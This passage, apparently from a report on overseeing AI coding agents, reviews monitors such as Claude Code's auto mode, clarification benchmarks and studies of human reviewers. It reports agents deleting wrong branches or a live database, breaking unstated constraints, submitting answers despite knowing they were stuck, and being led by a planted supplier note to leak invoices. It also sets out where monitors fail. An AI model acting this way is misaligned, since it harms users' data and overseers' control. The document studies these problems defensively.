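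In larger tests, keeping only the most useful features improved the distance method by more than ten percentage points on average. But choosing those features required examples of the new pictures, and the best features for one set of new pictures made the method worse on others.

Other methods treat a classifier's uncertainty about the right label as a sign of novelty, which confuses novelty with ambiguity. A photograph that contains several objects may have several right labels, so the classifier's uncertainty is high even when such photographs are familiar. When Li and colleagues tested how well uncertainty distinguished these photographs from new ones, it scored only about 0.6. Classifiers also gave many new pictures confident labels. Across 14 models, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted over 60% of new ones. With a language model that judged whether one sentence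 follows from another, over 90% of examples from two unfamiliar collections passed as familiar.

Disagreement between models is not a reliable sign that an input is new. Models trained on more data of familiar kinds come to agree with one another, and they may then agree about new inputs too. In one experiment, more training data made disagreement worse at detecting new inputs.

Density seems a more direct measure, but it leaves out half of the comparison. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is from a new source is higher when this ratio is higher:

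p(x | new source) / p(x | familiar source)

A density model estimates only the denominator of the ratio, which is how likely the familiar source is to produce a given input. In Li and colleagues' simplest example, familiar numbers cluster around 0 and new ones around 2, with the same spread. An accurate density model gives −2 and 2 the same low density, though −2 is almost certainly familiar and 2 is more likely new. The model can't tell them apart without some information about what the new source produces.

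One remedy is to add an "anything else" category and train on examples of it, but the classifier can still miss inputs unlike those examples. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra category, since they resemble cups, but it often failed with hamsters and mice. Similarly, a suspicion score fitted to known attacks may flag attacks that resemble them, but its training data contains no misread instructions.

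These results don't transfer directly to a monitor built on a large language model, which has been trained on far more than three kinds of object and can often work out what an unfamiliar command does. Li and colleagues find that training on broader data generally helps, although even the largest image model they tested still had an error of over 5% on a hard set. They also describe a drawback of training a classifier to give low confidence to everything unfamiliar. When they did this with a large set of outside pictures, the classifier's accuracy on altered versions of familiar pictures fell by more than 10%. The equivalent for a review team would be using up the day's reviews on harmless new brands of paint.

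### Detecting an unclear instruction

An ambiguous instruction can make a language model look more certain than it should. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that standard uncertainty scores were lower for ambiguous questions than for questions the model had answered wrongly. The model often settles on one reading. If an agent considers the request about branches 20 times and chooses the remote ones every time, a score based on agreement will show no uncertainty. For some models, having the model state its uncertainty in words worked better.

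Matsnev tested a version of that approach. At each step, the agent rates its confidence in its next action and separately rates how incomplete the request is. On the second scale, 0 means fully specified, 0.5 means at least one detail is open, and 1 means critical details are missing. The agent must ask a question if this rating is 0.5 or higher. Matsnev tried this on simulated shopping and household tasks, with key details removed from half of them. For example, "put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". He measured F1, which combines how many incomplete requests the agent catches with how often its questions are justified. Averaged over five language models, the separate rating improved F1 by about 0.28 over a single confidence rating.

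The absolute results are less impressive. With the separate rating, GPT-5.1 asked about 48% of the incomplete household requests, and 94% of its questions were justified. In the shopping tasks, it asked about only 10.5% of the incomplete requests, and about three quarters of its questions were about complete requests. The average F1 was 0.68 for household tasks and 0.46 for shopping. Since half of the requests were incomplete, an agent that asked every time would have scored 0.67. Matsnev also found that GPT-5.1 was overconfident on every benchmark, and that the additional ratings reduced the share of tasks the agents completed from 28.6% to 27.0%.

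In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models followed a helper's instructions to place pieces, and asked more questions when they were less sure which piece the helper meant. The link was too weak to give a clean rule for when to ask. Training can strengthen the signal. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that learned when to ask and chose correctly on 84% of a mix of clear and vague instructions. However, *LHAW* (2026) lists recognising missing information among the things current agents can't yet do robustly.

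A monitor that uses the agent's own uncertainty as its score will repeat these mistakes. It could instead read the instruction independently and compare what the user asked for with what the agent is about to do.

### How auto mode judges an action

Claude Code's auto mode works this way. It produces a decision to allow or block and not a ranking, but it is a test of whether one judgement can cover several kinds of problem. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

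- It is overeager, so it understands the goal but does more than the user would approve, such as using a password it happened to find.
- It makes an honest mistake about what an action affects, for instance by taking a shared resource for a test copy.
- A prompt injection has turned it to an attacker's purpose.
- It is misaligned and pursues a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it did not then see in practice.

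The response to all four causes is to block the action. Anthropic tuned the monitor for overeagerness and honest mistakes, the two that involve no malice, because it had real examples of them.

The monitor's central rule is that an action is authorised only if the user asked for it or approves it. "Clean up my branches" therefore doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is a question, not an order. This is conservatism applied by a monitor, with the user's words as the boundary. The monitor only has to check whether the user clearly asked for the remote branches to be deleted, so it doesn't need to estimate how likely it is that the user meant the local ones.

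Other parts of the monitor's instructions deal with danger and unfamiliarity. It has more than twenty rules for blocking actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on untrusted sources, or bypass review and affect other people's work. Exceptions allow some harmless actions, such as installing software the project already lists. By default, the monitor trusts only the code repository the user is working in, but users can add other systems. It treats any unlisted server as external, even a harmless one, so this is a novelty rule whose boundary the user sets by hand.

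Many routine actions, such as reading a file, skip the monitor. Anthropic compared giving the monitor the user's messages and the agent's commands with giving it more or less information. Adding the agent's explanations and the results of its commands made it do worse on the test of overeager actions. With only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some actions that users had plainly requested. A separate program scans what the agent reads for hidden instructions and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

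The monitor checks actions in two stages. In the first, a language model answers yes or no without reasoning, under orders to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, the same model looks again and reasons through the case before deciding. Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| | False positives on 10,000 real calls | False negatives on 52 real overeager actions | False negatives on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
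|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts the false alarms on 10,000 calls from about 850 to 40, but lets through more of the dangerous actions. At these rates, the team with 50 bad actions in 10,000 would have about 42 of them blocked, along with 40 good ones. A person could check all the blocked actions within a budget of 100 reviews, whereas the reviewers guided by a malice score caught about eight bad actions. The comparison favors auto mode because it assumes the team's bad actions are like the 52 in Anthropic's test, but it shows how much a better target for the score could matter.

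Fifty-two actions is a small sample. If the monitor missed nine, the true false-negative rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic also ran the tests itself and used the same 52 actions to tune the first stage.

Anthropic examined the misses and found that in most of them the monitor had detected the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a change to shared systems, but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. In one example, the user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the monitor took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history. In others, it treated approval of an earlier, similar action as permission for the new one. In all these cases, the monitor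 misjudged what the operator meant. Anthropic tried to correct these errors by changing the monitor's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested auto mode on 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the target, reach or risk was not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far. Some never reached the monitor, but among the 160 actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, because they deliberately chose ambiguous cases. Anthropic's figures describe ordinary work, in which most requests are presumably clear enough. Both sets of results fit a monitor that recognises danger well but judges permission much less well. Auto mode's documentation,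 which Willison quotes, also warns that it may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous.

More people now depend on that judgement. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default on every plan, though users and administrators can choose another mode.

### Checking what a command does

Some of a monitor's uncertainty is about what a command will do, rather than the agent's intent or the user's meaning. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to remove old build files and compile a program again. The same command deletes only the build files in one project but also deletes the source code in another, because each project defines "clean" differently. More training data wouldn't help the monitor determine which project it was in, and the user may not know what the command does either.

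Wu and colleagues built a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and records the changes. A language model then compares the changes with the user's request. If the model approves, the system keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

Wu and colleagues tested it on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that destroyed files, and on 102 matching tasks in which the same command ran a safe tool. When the language model was given only the conversation and the command, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked the command in 61.8% of the safe ones. When it was also given predicted effects, harm fell to 3.9%, but it still blocked 61.8% of the safe tasks. With the observed effects, harm was 7.8% and it blocked only 1.0% of the safe tasks. Under Auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended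 in harm, though Wu and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.6 Luna as the monitor instead of Anthropic's model.

Wu and colleagues designed the matching tasks, which suit a method that observes effects. On a broader set of tasks by other researchers, their system still had the lowest rate of harm at 6.7%, followed by auto mode at 14.8%. A trial run can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, so they cut off the copy's network access and record attempts to connect. For the old branches, the record would show that the agent had tried to contact the remote repository, but the monitor would still have to decide whether the user wanted those branches deleted.

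## Do current AI agents ask when they should?

If a monitor can't tell whether the user wanted the remote branches deleted, it has to guess, whereas the agent can ask. Current agents ask more questions when a task is hard. But in tests where the experimenters know which questions are needed, agents often fail to ask them, and many of the questions they do ask are irrelevant.

### What Claude Code asks about

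Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions, so they had Claude sort them by complexity and by the reason the work stopped. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. The rate of user interruptions also rose with complexity, but more slowly.

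Some accounts of the study instead report that Claude Code asked more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Both comparisons seem to be true. Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a post by a content-management software company, gives rates for the most complex tasks, presumably read off Anthropic's chart. On those tasks, Claude Code asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, where a turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops.

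Anthropic also lists the most common reasons on each side.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
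| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about a quarter of the agent's stops were for the reasons that matter most to conservatism, an unclear request or an action that needed approval. Nearly a third of users' interruptions gave the agent missing context or corrections, and some of these might have been unnecessary if the agent had asked first.

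An agent's questions matter more as users stop checking each step. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users partly made up for this by interrupting more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic found a similar pattern among customers who build their own agents on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where an agent probably has more to ask about. All these figures are from before auto mode became the default.

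Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent shows the user its whole plan for approval before starting, may also affect how often Claude stops to ask.

### Why counting questions isn't enough

The number of questions an agent asks doesn't show whether it asks when it should. Suppose an agent gets 100 tasks, 20 of which leave out something only the user knows, and it asks a question in 20 tasks. If it picked the 20 incomplete tasks, it did perfectly. If it picked 20 at random, then on average it caught four of the incomplete tasks, missed 16, and interrupted the user unnecessarily 16 times.

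A proper test therefore needs cases where a question is necessary and cases where it isn't. Researchers usually report recall, the share of necessary questions that the agent asked, and precision, the share of its questions that were necessary. The random agent scores 20% on both, which means it missed 80% of the necessary questions and 80% of the questions it asked were unnecessary.

The training experiments in *CLEAT* illustrate the problem with counting questions. The trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. But some methods that asked at similar rates differed substantially in how often they made the right choice across both vague and clear instructions.

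Checking whether the agent finished the task doesn't show whether it asked when it should have either, because an agent can guess right. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents using websites had to select the item a user wanted, with the help of pictures from the user's point of view. Four models succeeded in 78 of 112 runs on tasks that called for clarification. In 69 of those successes, at least two items still fitted the request when the agent chose, and the agent had received a clarifying answer in only three. An operator who looked only at the results would have greatly overestimated how often the agents knew which item the user wanted.

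### Tests with deliberate gaps

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 database and programming tasks and spoiled three to five essential details in each. A task about a motor-racing database might mention "quick pit stops" without saying how quick, and another might ask about schools in northern California but name schools in the south. The agent could ask questions of a human simulated by a language model. If a question concerned a spoiled detail, the simulated human supplied the information needed. Otherwise it replied that the question was irrelevant. Reviewers rejected any spoiled detail that an agent could work out by searching or by a lucky guess, so an agent had to ask about every one to complete the task.

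In the table, a model completed a task if it succeeded at least once in three tries.

| Model and type of task | Completed with all details given | Completed when it had to ask | Gaps missed | Irrelevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 86.0% | 44.7% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 77.3% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 40.8% | 64.4% |
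| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 38.8% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, programming | 67.3% | 2.0% | 76.5% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 73.0% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 63.8% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 65.4% | 73.7% |

The test's design partly explains the collapse in completed tasks. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of noticing each of four gaps, it notices all four in only about 14% of attempts. In ordinary work, one wrong guess matters less because a user can often correct it afterwards. The design is a weaker explanation for the missed gaps themselves. On the programming tasks, every model missed more than 60% of them, perhaps because the models could make a plausible guess from general engineering habits.

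The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models mostly held a wrong belief and carried on, so the option to ask made little difference. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed problems more often, but in 45% of one class of its failures, its written reasoning acknowledged that it was stuck and it submitted an answer anyway. A better measure of uncertainty wouldn't be enough for an agent like that, because it already recognizes that it is stuck and doesn't act on it.

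Most of the gaps became apparent only during the work. When Opus 4.6 could read the database tasks but not look at the databases, it asked about 11% of the gaps, down from 61%. An agent that consulted its operator only at the start, by asking questions or getting a plan approved, would therefore not ask about many of them. The car-painting agent has the same problem, because it finds the museum's motor carriage only when it is halfway through.

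Newer models don't seem to have solved this. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including two from the GPT-5.6 family, in four harnesses, which are the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work. Each of the 48 tasks had one complete version and six in which either the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. The study ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

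In three of the harnesses, agents asked a question in only 8.5% to 10.7% of the runs with an incomplete instruction. In the fourth, NullClaw, the same five models asked in 26.6%. So whether an agent asks depends a good deal on the software around the model, and a developer may be able to make agents ask more often by changing that software, without training a new model.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. This assumes the answer would have supplied everything that was missing.

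| What was wrong with the instruction | Finished the task | Finished it within the constraints | Estimate with questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
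| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The bottom row is the most worrying for oversight because agents finished the task as often as they did with complete instructions, but broke the intended constraints every time. Since none of these runs succeeded, an estimated gain of 3.2 points means that agents asked in only about 4% of them, if the tasks they asked about were of average difficulty. A similar calculation for missing goals gives about a third. Agents ask less often about missing constraints because they can finish without knowing what they must leave alone, whereas they get stuck and ask when they don't know what to produce.

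In one scheduling task, the experimenters had removed a ban on access to certain material, so it is a little harsh to blame an agent for breaking a rule that nobody told it about. Conservatism is meant for this kind of case, though, because a conservative agent would ask before using anything that nobody had approved, even if it didn't know about the ban.

An agent can also ask too much, by asking the user questions it could answer from its own records. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests phone agents on tasks that lack two kinds of detail, those the agent can work out from the user's history and those only the user knows. The best agent asked for just 44.3% of the details that only the user knew. Between 60% and 77% of the agents' questions were necessary.

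These percentages aren't comparable with one another, because each test defines a necessary question differently. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* says that there is no rigorous, standard way to compare how reliably agents report uncertainty, and that nobody independently verifies the companies' own tests. Still, agents left many necessary questions unasked in every test, and the tests covered several kinds of work and models from several companies.

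### Letting another program decide when to ask

In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) have an outside program, rather than the agent, decide whether to get help, which could be a person's reply, a laboratory result or a database search. The agent first drafts an answer on its own. Before deciding, the program estimates how likely help is to make that answer materially better.

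As in learning to defer, that estimate differs from the agent's confidence, because a confident agent may be wrong about something the user could correct in a sentence.

The program should ask as seldom as possible while keeping this probability below a chosen limit ε:

P(the agent acts alone | help would have improved the result) ≤ ε

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy is to ask whenever the probability that help would matter exceeds a fixed threshold. The rule resembles the cutoff for human reviews but ignores stakes, so a wrongly chosen font and a deleted database each count as one missed case.

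Nobody knows the true probability in advance, so the program works with a score and a threshold, λ, and adjusts them as it goes. It can find out whether help mattered only by getting help and comparing the two answers. Like the content moderators who never looked at a video, it would otherwise learn nothing about low-scoring cases, so it also asks at random in a small share, μ, of the cases below the threshold. Whenever help turns out to have mattered, it changes the threshold:

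new λ = λ − (η/p) × (m − α)

Here α is the share of helpful cases the designers are willing to miss, and η sets the step size. The program would ask in such a case with probability p, which is 1 above the threshold and μ below it, and would miss the case with probability m = 1 − p.

Suppose λ is 0.5, α and μ are both 0.1, and η is 0.01. If the program asks about a high-scoring case and help matters, λ rises to 0.501, and the program becomes slightly less likely to ask. If the program randomly checks a low-scoring case and finds that help mattered, λ drops to 0.42. The drop is much larger than the rise because each case found this way represents about ten similar cases, nine of which the program didn't check. Over time, the increases and decreases balance when the program misses 10% of the cases in which help would matter.

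A theorem limits how far the missed share can differ from the target for any data, but the limit is loose at first. With these settings and 95% confidence, it allows a missed share of up to about 30% after 10,000 cases in which help would have mattered, and up to about 12% after a million. In the experiments, the missed share settled at the target.

Those experiments tested three fairly small or old models on medical diagnosis, database questions, household plans and mathematics. For each model and task, Kiyani and colleagues first let the model decide when to get help and recorded the share of cases where help would have been useful but the model didn't get it. They then gave the outside program that same share as its target. A version that learned from the text of each request used help less often than the model had in all 12 combinations of model and task. A version that learned to correct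 the model's own confidence did so in 11. Uncorrected confidence was unreliable and sometimes led to far more requests for help than the model would have made.

This is good evidence that an agent's decisions about when to ask can be improved without retraining it. It is weaker evidence about asking people, because the help came from stored information or a stronger AI model instead of a human. On most of the tasks, the program could also use the right answers to judge whether help had worked. With a real user, it would have to rely on another signal, such as whether the agent changed its plan after the reply.

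The random questions also take up many reviews. If a team has 10,000 actions and 100 reviews a day, asking about just 1% of the low-scoring actions would use nearly all its reviews. The method fixes the share of missed cases and lets the number of questions vary. Under a review budget, the number of questions is fixed, so the share of missed cases varies instead.

### Rewarding useful questions

The alternative is to train the agent to make better decisions itself. Trinh and colleagues did this with Qwen3 32B, a medium-sized language model, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and learns from a numerical reward. The model received 0.3 for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of the task, it also received a reward equal to the fraction of the gaps it had found.

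These numbers determine how sure the model should be before it asks. A question with probability r of hitting a gap earns 0.3r − 0.1(1 − r) on average, which is positive when r is above 25%. In a task with four gaps, each new gap it hits also adds 0.25 to the final reward, which lowers the break-even point to about 15%. The reward therefore favours asking even when five out of six questions will be useless. This may be sensible for an agent that asks too little, but an operator overseeing a dozen agents would probably want a higher penalty for useless questions.

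Trinh and colleagues trained the model on 120 database tasks and, in a separate run, on 120 programming tasks, then tested it on 30 others. After training, it found more of the gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and completed more tasks. Training on either type also improved its questions on the other, so it seems to have learned something more general than which database terms tend to be vague. Thirty tasks is a small test, though. Every task in the collection also has at least three gaps, so the model had no practice with instructions that need no questions.

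Anthropic describes training Claude in a similar way, using ambiguous scenarios and reinforcing the choice to pause instead of assuming. It cites Claude Code asking more questions on complex tasks as a sign of what this training achieves. But a model without the training might also ask more when a task is harder, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of training. Comparing the same model before and after training, as in the Qwen3 experiment, would be more convincing.

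### When agents act without asking

An agent that doesn't ask could still be cautious and leave the doubtful part alone, but often it acts. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji and colleagues gave three programming agents, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, 69 kinds of routine maintenance job, such as deleting old branches. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it named the target, and whether it concerned a contained system or a shared one.

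With approval requests switched off, the agents changed the wrong thing or did more than the job required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the combination of agent and model. They changed the wrong thing mainly because the target was vague, such as "the old one". Most of the instructions were vague on purpose, so agents in ordinary use should overstep much less often. The experiment also suggests why developers may not notice the problem. Agents that were quicker to act could complete more jobs but also overstep more, so a test that scores only completed jobs rewards guessing.

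Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses rely on. An agent reportedly deleted the company's live database and its backups while working on a task in the test environment. The instruction hadn't spelled out that the agent must stay there. Huang and colleagues' experiment also involved a missing constraint, but the PocketOS incident involved real customers.

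Better questions would prevent such accidents only when the agent is unsure of its scope. An agent that knowingly exceeds its scope to get the job done has nothing to ask about.

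## Do human reviewers catch what is sent to them?

Audits and questions from an agent don't help if the reviewer approves a bad action without noticing. The earlier examples mostly set h, the chance that a reviewer catches a bad action, between 0.5 and 1. Anthropic measured h at 0.136 for people approving an agent's commands.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

For a study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command ran nothing dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

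The testers caught the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Using both checks would have raised the total from 937 to 943. Six cases are too few for a precise rate, but these testers would have added very little as a second check.

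The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Fatigue is the natural explanation for the drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

The testers also had no work of their own to lose, and a developer whose files were at risk might read more carefully. But knowing that they were being evaluated should have made the testers more careful, if anything. Anthropic was testing its own product a week before making it the default. It gives no false-positive rate for this study, and a monitor that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Its earlier tests on real commands suggest that auto mode blocks few harmless ones, so excessive blocking probably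 doesn't explain the gap.

A more important limit is that the planted commands were plainly dangerous. No tester had private knowledge that would help judge them, whereas a user who asks an agent to clean up old branches knows which branches they meant. Auto mode did badly on ambiguous requests when Ji and colleagues tested it. The planted-command study is good evidence for letting a monitor block obvious dangers, but it doesn't show that a monitor would judge what the operator wanted better than the operator would.

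### Approvals in ordinary use

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

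These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what gets flagged. Suppose the safety systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions. At rates of 6.3% and 2.4%, about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would be harmful, so auto mode would have done slightly worse overall. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may do different work. The grading model had to judge what each user had asked for, which is the hardest judgement for monitors. The comparison covers real work with real stakes, but it is weaker evidence than the study with testers.

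Many users have stopped reviewing actions. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without prompts, so h was zero. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effects.

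In surveys, many developers say they approve agents' actions without close review. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Just under half said they read the requests carefully, a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved by default. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, the figure was 61%. It was higher among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents, which might have explained both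 their knowledge of problems and their lack of close review.

Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither measures how many bad actions reviewers let through. Still, they make it unlikely that only Anthropic's paid testers approve actions carelessly.

### Why do users reject more plans than commands?

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A rejection rate depends on how much there is to reject as well as on how much attention people pay, so this difference doesn't by itself show that people pay more attention to plans.

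A plan contains many choices, and a user may object to any of them. Suppose users object to each choice as often as they object to a single command, which is 3% of the time. They would then object to at least one choice in 39% of plans with 16 independent choices, since 1 − 0.97¹⁶ is about 0.39. The number 16 is invented, but this effect could explain the whole gap even if users read plans no more carefully than commands.

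Plans also arrive less often, which may leave users with more attention for each one. This fits the study with testers, who caught 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% later. But they missed most of the commands even early on, so a long run of prompts in the same session can't be the main reason they missed so many.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tests this more directly. People from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions. One group had to review all 18. For another group, a model approved eight acceptable actions and left the participants to review the other ten, including all seven bad ones. The first group blocked 59.6% of the bad actions and the second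 53.9%, so fewer prompts brought no improvement, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

The remaining explanation is that users can judge a plan by whether it matches what they want, which they already know. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey mostly stepped in for reasons of this kind: the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they requested (51%). Only 34% stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command, but misunderstandings may be more common than risky commands.

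Users push back more on plans, but the data don't show why, or whether users would notice a dangerous step inside a plan. To find out, researchers would have to plant the same danger in plans and in single prompts, and vary how often each appeared.

### What the prompt shows

An alert reviewer can still lack the facts needed to judge a request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in a supplier's file leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the reviewer would have to see the earlier steps to know what is wrong.

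They had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, with one of four versions of the prompt.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests caught | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instruction and a full log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
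| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their effect stated | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With only 20 people per version, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, and Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis. Still, h rose from under half to about three quarters as the prompt improved. That is a large gain for a team limited to a fixed number of reviews, but it may disappear if the limit is reviewers' time, because reviews with the best prompt took about twice as long as those with the short description and caught about 1.7 times as many unsafe requests.

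People may disagree about whether less clear-cut actions should be caught. In Yan's study, 88.2% of the participants who reviewed every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but only 20.6% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Yan counted both actions as going too far, but many participants presumably welcomed the call. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three kinds of reviewer and label 125 agent actions. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of them safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe. Real reviewers might differ by more or less than this.

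Letting people write their own rules didn't solve the problem. A third group in Yan's study decided beforehand whether the assistant could spend, send, delete or read private information without asking. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 66.8% of the bad actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed each action individually. The two figures cover slightly different cases, because people never saw requests for actions they had already ruled out. But the group with rules also blocked fewer bad actions overall, and felt about as much in control as the others. A conservative agent that refers every unfamiliar action to its operator would depend on answers like these.

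### Rare dangers and repeated alerts

People caught a far larger share of bad actions in the two smaller studies than in Anthropic's.

| Study | Who decided | How common bad requests were | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers doing coding work | One planted in each session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people from outside software | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

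The studies differ in many ways, including how technical the requests were and whether people had other work to do. But the pattern fits the low-prevalence effect, a well-established finding that people doing visual searches miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a classic experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

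Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 in one session, so half the cases they saw had cancer. The hospital's radiologists, who rarely see cancer in normal screening, missed a much higher percentage of the cancers than the six did.

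Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that the effect comes mainly from searchers demanding more evidence before they say a target is there, and less from losing the ability to tell a target from a distraction. In several experiments the effect was stronger when people learned after each case whether they had been right, because they were nearly always right to say there was no target. Users of an agent may get similar feedback each time they approve a command and nothing goes wrong.

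If this carries over to agents, a good monitor should raise h as well as p. Only 0.5% of the team's daily actions are bad, compared with about half of the 82 that auto mode would block, so reviewers who saw only those 82 would have a reason to expect trouble.

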